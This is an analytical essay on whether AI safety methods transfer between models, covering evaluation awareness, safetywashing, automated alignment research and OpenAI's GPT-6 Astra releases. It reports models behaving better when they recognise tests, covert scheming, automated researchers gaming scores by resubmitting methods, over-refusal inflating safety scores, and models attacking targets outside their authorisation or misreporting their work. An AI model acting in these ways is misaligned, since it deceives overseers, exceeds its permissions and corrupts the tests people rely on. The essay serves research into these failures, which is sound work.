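If transfer depends on shared causes, people should find better precedents by asking how a case worked than what it looked like. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this idea. The paper presents a benchmark for computer simulations of policy, and an appendix describes an earlier system built on 57 cases. Thirty of these are historical, from fields such as finance, aviation, public health and nuclear technology. The researchers assigned each case to one of seven mechanisms by which governance fails. In an enforcement gap, for instance, people can see a violation but nobody has the power to punish it.

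Two kinds of program then used the historical cases to identify the mechanism in AI cases. One matched descriptions by how similar their text was, and had the right mechanism among its top two answers 37% of the time. The other, a language model that reasoned about the mechanism, did so 86% of the time.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The paper also lists the 86% for a test that separates older cases from recent ones by date, and text matching scores 48% on that test. The 86% also comes from lenient scoring, and it falls to 45% when only the language model's first answer counts. Some of the analogies may also have been in the model's training data, since the researchers accepted only analogies that other people had already drawn in public.

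A more serious weakness is that the researchers assigned the labels themselves, so a program scores well by agreeing with them. When another model labelled all 57 cases without seeing their answers, it chose the same mechanism 56% of the time. The researchers also recorded which safeguard had failed in each case, but this label matched the findings of an official inquiry in only four of the eight cases where they could compare the two. Le and colleagues include the appendix as background and do not claim its results as findings of the new paper.

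The test also requires only recognizing a type of failure, which is easier than predicting whether a remedy will work. A program might correctly identify that an AI law and an old shipping rule both failed because companies moved abroad, but be unable to predict whether an international agreement would solve the problem for AI. To test such predictions, outsiders would have to label the cases and record which remedies people tried in each. Researchers could then check whether remedies that worked in one case also worked in others with the same mechanism.

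## When the precedent is a technique that worked on one model

An AI developer can test a safety technique by training one copy of a model with it and comparing that copy with an unchanged one. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so laboratory results can give much better evidence than treaties about whether a measure caused an improvement. A laboratory result becomes a precedent when a developer expects the same training to work on the next model, which may be larger, learn from different data and perform different tasks.

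Suppose a company's model often claims to have finished tasks that it hasn't. The company trains it to report its work honestly and tests it on 5,000 tasks before and after the training. False reports fall from 20% to 4%, and the company plans to use the same training on its next model.

### What counts as one case

If the company claims only that the training improved this model, each of the 5,000 tasks is a case. If it claims that the training improves models in general, it has one case. Its uncertainty about the average effect on models has two parts:

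(standard error)² = B² / m + W² / (m × n)

m is the number of models trained, and n is the number of tasks each one attempts. B is how much the effect varies from model to model, and W is how much results vary from task to task within a model. Adding tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from W. In this example W is about 45 percentage points, and the table assumes B is 8.

| Models trained | Tasks per model | Standard error of the average effect |
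|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 8.0 points |
| 1 | 50,000 | 8.0 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |

Using ten times as many tasks doesn't visibly reduce the error, while spreading the original 5,000 over five models cuts it by more than half. The company can't estimate B from one model, so the value of 8 is a guess. If the guess is right, the company should expect false reports in the next model to fall by about 16 points, with a standard deviation of 11, so a fall of only 5 points would not be surprising.

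### Comparisons that a laboratory can make

Machine-learning researchers can build their own comparison groups, and each one tests a different rival explanation of the improvement.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The untreated model | The model would have scored this well anyway |
| A copy given irrelevant training of equal length | Any extra training would have had this effect |
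| Repeated training runs with different random starts | One run was lucky |
| Held-out tests, which the developers did not use while designing the method | The model learned the style of the tests |
| Models from other families | The method depends on a peculiarity of one model |

Irrelevant training works like a placebo in medicine. If the company trains a copy on an equal number of well-written cookery lessons and its false reports fall from 20% to 13%, only 9 points of the reported 16-point drop, from 20% to 4%, come from the lessons in honesty. Repeated runs can also show that the reported result was unusually good. If five runs of the honesty training end at 4%, 9%, 11%, 12% and 14%, their average is 10%, and the company happened to report its best run.

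A method can also reduce a bad behaviour by making the model do less of everything. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so researchers also need to check how the model handles harmless requests.

None of these comparisons shows how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, because every model in them is taking a test.

### When the model recognizes the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the misbehaviour that researchers measure is

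measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of tests the model recognizes, a is how often it misbehaves in those, and b is how often it misbehaves in the rest.

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it does not, and it recognizes 20% of tests. The measured rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4%. If training only raises the share of tests it recognizes to 80%, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, yet the model still misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test. Repeated runs would show the same fall, and so would held-out tests if the model recognized those too.

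This problem complicates a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They trained models against *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers have not approved, and measured how often the models took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in counterfactual tests, reasoning that they were in an evaluation caused models to take fewer covert actions. The drop in covert actions after training may therefore come partly from the models getting better at recognising tests.

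Awareness explains some of the improvement only if it increased between the first test and the second. If b fell as well, the training did some good. Researchers could try to measure b by looking only at the tests a model failed to recognize, but those tests may differ from the others in difficulty or subject. It is fairer to keep the task the same and change what the model believes about its situation.

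Evaluation awareness can increase without any safety training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a large increase in models' stated awareness after reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability. It also cites Bharadwaj and Kirk, who tracked the open model OLMo-3 through its stages of training. Stated awareness was negligible after the first stage, when the model learned from general text. It rose when the model learned from example answers, fell when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again when it was rewarded for answers that a program could check. A developer who adds an honesty method and more reinforcement learning at the same time could easily credit the method with an improvement that came from awareness.

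Researchers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) without stating that they suspected a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews ways of detecting such silent awareness. Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test doesn't reveal whether it had noticed at the time. Researchers can also train a simple detector on the model's internal activity, using prompts that openly say whether the user is real or an evaluator. A third approach is to build a *model organism*, a model that researchers give a known trait in order to study it. One such model adds type hints, which are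 notes about the kind of data a piece of code expects, only when it believes it is in an evaluation. Researchers can therefore infer what the model believes from the type hints, even if it writes nothing about tests. When researchers shifted its internal activity towards its pattern in ordinary use, it behaved less as it does in evaluations.

The company in the example could use the same adjustment as an extra comparison. If its honesty training still helps after researchers suppress the model's awareness, awareness probably does not explain the result. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* calls the evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour mixed, so awareness may not explain every good score.

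### When the next model is simply more capable

Capability is a second confounder, because developers usually apply their newest safety methods to their newest and most capable models, and capability also affects scores on safety tests.

Ren, Basart and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave 26 chat models ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's results into one capability score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

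| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

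For comparison, scores on two American college admission tests in mathematics have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general capability about as strongly as the two mathematics tests correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues use the word *safetywashing* for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

The correlations could instead arise because the firms that build the most capable chat models also give them the most safety training. Ren and colleagues' results for 27 *base models*, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, make this explanation less likely. Among these models, capability still had a correlation of 70% with TruthfulQA scores and −66% with sycophancy.

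A gain in capability can hide the effect of a good safety method or make a useless one look effective. Suppose a new model is one step more capable than the last and has had a new kind of safety training. If a benchmark score normally rises by 6 points per step and this time rises by 9, only 3 of those points could come from the training. If the score normally falls by 6 points per step and this time falls by 2, the result suggests that the training added 4 points.

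Comparing a model with an untreated copy of itself largely avoids this problem, because both start with the same capability. Ren and colleagues give an example from *calibration*, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model. But across different language models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, so it mostly reflects differences in capability.

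### Ten faults and 28 human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several of these comparisons in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them look for training methods that reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy and compliance with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help.

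Four AI agents first surveyed the literature on each fault. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the results so far, and choose a method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
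4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Receive its scores on three to five benchmarks and share them with the others.

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

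Each fault also had one held-out benchmark that the automated researchers never saw. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. If the methods were useless and each had an even chance of doing better, all ten would do so once in 1,024 times. The chosen methods also did better on almost every fault in open-ended conversations with Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model invents new situations to provoke the fault.

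The content of the training mattered, so extra training alone doesn't explain the results. On deception, one of the worst methods that still achieved a positive score made the model significantly more deceptive in the audit than it was without the extra training.

The effect on general ability is less certain. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. But this check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, and instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

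Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea did not improve their results.

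This comparison favours the machines, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. Each fault also had about 150 automated methods but only about four human ideas. If all of them came from the same distribution of quality, the best would be an automated one about 97% of the time (150 / 154), and the machines would win on all seven faults about 82% of the time even though their ideas were no better on average. Chen and colleagues say that they do not treat this as a direct comparison, and that taking the best of many noisy scores biases the automated result upwards.

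Some automated researchers exploited that noise. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and Chen and colleagues excluded them all.

### Fixes that did not carry over

Chen and colleagues had one team work on *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, but scored the team on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. But on two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, so it made the model worse on one of them.

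They repeated this test with jailbreaks, using three teams and a different benchmark for each. Every team improved on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks it had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who had looked only at the first benchmark would have had a precise, repeatable result but learned almost nothing about other jailbreaks.

Testing on several benchmarks gives better protection, but not a guarantee. In another run, Chen and colleagues accepted only unusually original methods for reducing sycophancy. The winning method scored higher on the benchmarks than the winner of the ordinary run, but it did worse in the Petri audit and barely improved on the untrained model.

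A fix may also address only one cause of a fault. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because someone told it to, and they chose held-out tests that target the same cause as the original tests. Their good results therefore show that a fix for lying under pressure works in new situations that put the model under pressure. A company whose next model lies for another reason would need a different precedent.

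### From small models to large ones

The small models had about two to seven billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. For each fault, Chen and colleagues repeated the chosen method on one larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the gain on the held-out benchmark remained. The largest of these models had at most about 33 billion parameters.

The study is a much stronger precedent for the claim that automated researchers can find a fix for a measurable fault than for the claim that a particular fix works. The first claim rests on ten cases using five small models, and the second on only two models, one small and one larger. Chen and colleagues also picked small models with a lot of room to improve. That was sensible, since a method can't fix a fault that is barely there, but the same fix may help much less in a model that already behaves fairly well.

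They later worked with much larger models, though not to test the earlier fixes. Each time, the automated researchers started a new search and tried to reduce ten faults together. On open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, a week of searching lowered the average Petri score, where 10 is worst, from 6.2 to 4.9 and from 6.5 to 4.3 respectively. The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

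These runs are evidence that the search can work on large models. But the automated researchers were trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. A score can also depend heavily on refusals. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

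They also rejected methods that made a large model show more awareness of the audit. A judge looked for signs of awareness in the conversations, so this check could have missed awareness the model didn't express.

The August study may not support handing alignment research in general over to AI, because a trustworthy score was a support factor in its success. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could produce a convincing safety case with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues limit their own conclusion to faults that researchers can already measure.

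They did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Companies that turn models into agents need to know whether the fixes survive it, because such training rewards a model for completing tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as its most aligned model. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked something other than its authorized target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra.

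The difference is large, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment training during the August pause. Evaluation awareness is another possible explanation. The news site Transformer describes Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated and says this raises the concern that it behaved well in order to pass.

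A different test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

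Both results can be accurate because the tasks were different. AISI's result counts completed attacks, so capability may also explain part of it. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, Sol would have needed to succeed in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97% to produce these figures. In that case, Astra might be much better at attacking than Sol but no more inclined to do it.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

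GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's standard and GPT-6.1 Astra did not. This suggests that the earlier alignment methods failed to transfer only if GPT-6.1 Astra received them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the released model, has a section on "Alignment Values Training". The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra do not say whether it had the same training, how much further reinforcement learning followed, or whether the two models were built on the same base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says only that OpenAI will keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6.

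Not knowing whether GPT-6.1 Astra received the earlier methods makes its failure much weaker evidence about whether they carry over to new models. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that they do. If she knows the model received them, and thinks it had a 20% chance of falling short if they carry over and a 70% chance if they don't, the failure lowers her estimate from 70% to 40%. If she instead thinks there is only an even chance that it received them, and that it had a 50% chance of falling short without them, the same failure lowers her estimate only to 58%.

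The cause was also unknown when OpenAI shelved the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. Training against laziness may therefore have undone some of the earlier restraint, the possibility Chen and colleagues left untested. OpenAI could check by taking two copies of the model from before that training, training only one of them against laziness, and comparing how often each goes beyond its permissions.

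The public learned about this failure because OpenAI disclosed it. Companies normally publish detailed safety reports on the models they release, which are the models that passed. Anyone who judges alignment methods from these reports is therefore relying on cases selected for their success.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar fault was one of the reasons OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

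GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores may not mean similar behaviour. Suppose both models misbehave in 5.2% of all tests but in only 2% of the tests they recognize. If the older model recognizes 60% of the tests and the newer one recognizes 80%, the older model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize and the newer one in 18%.
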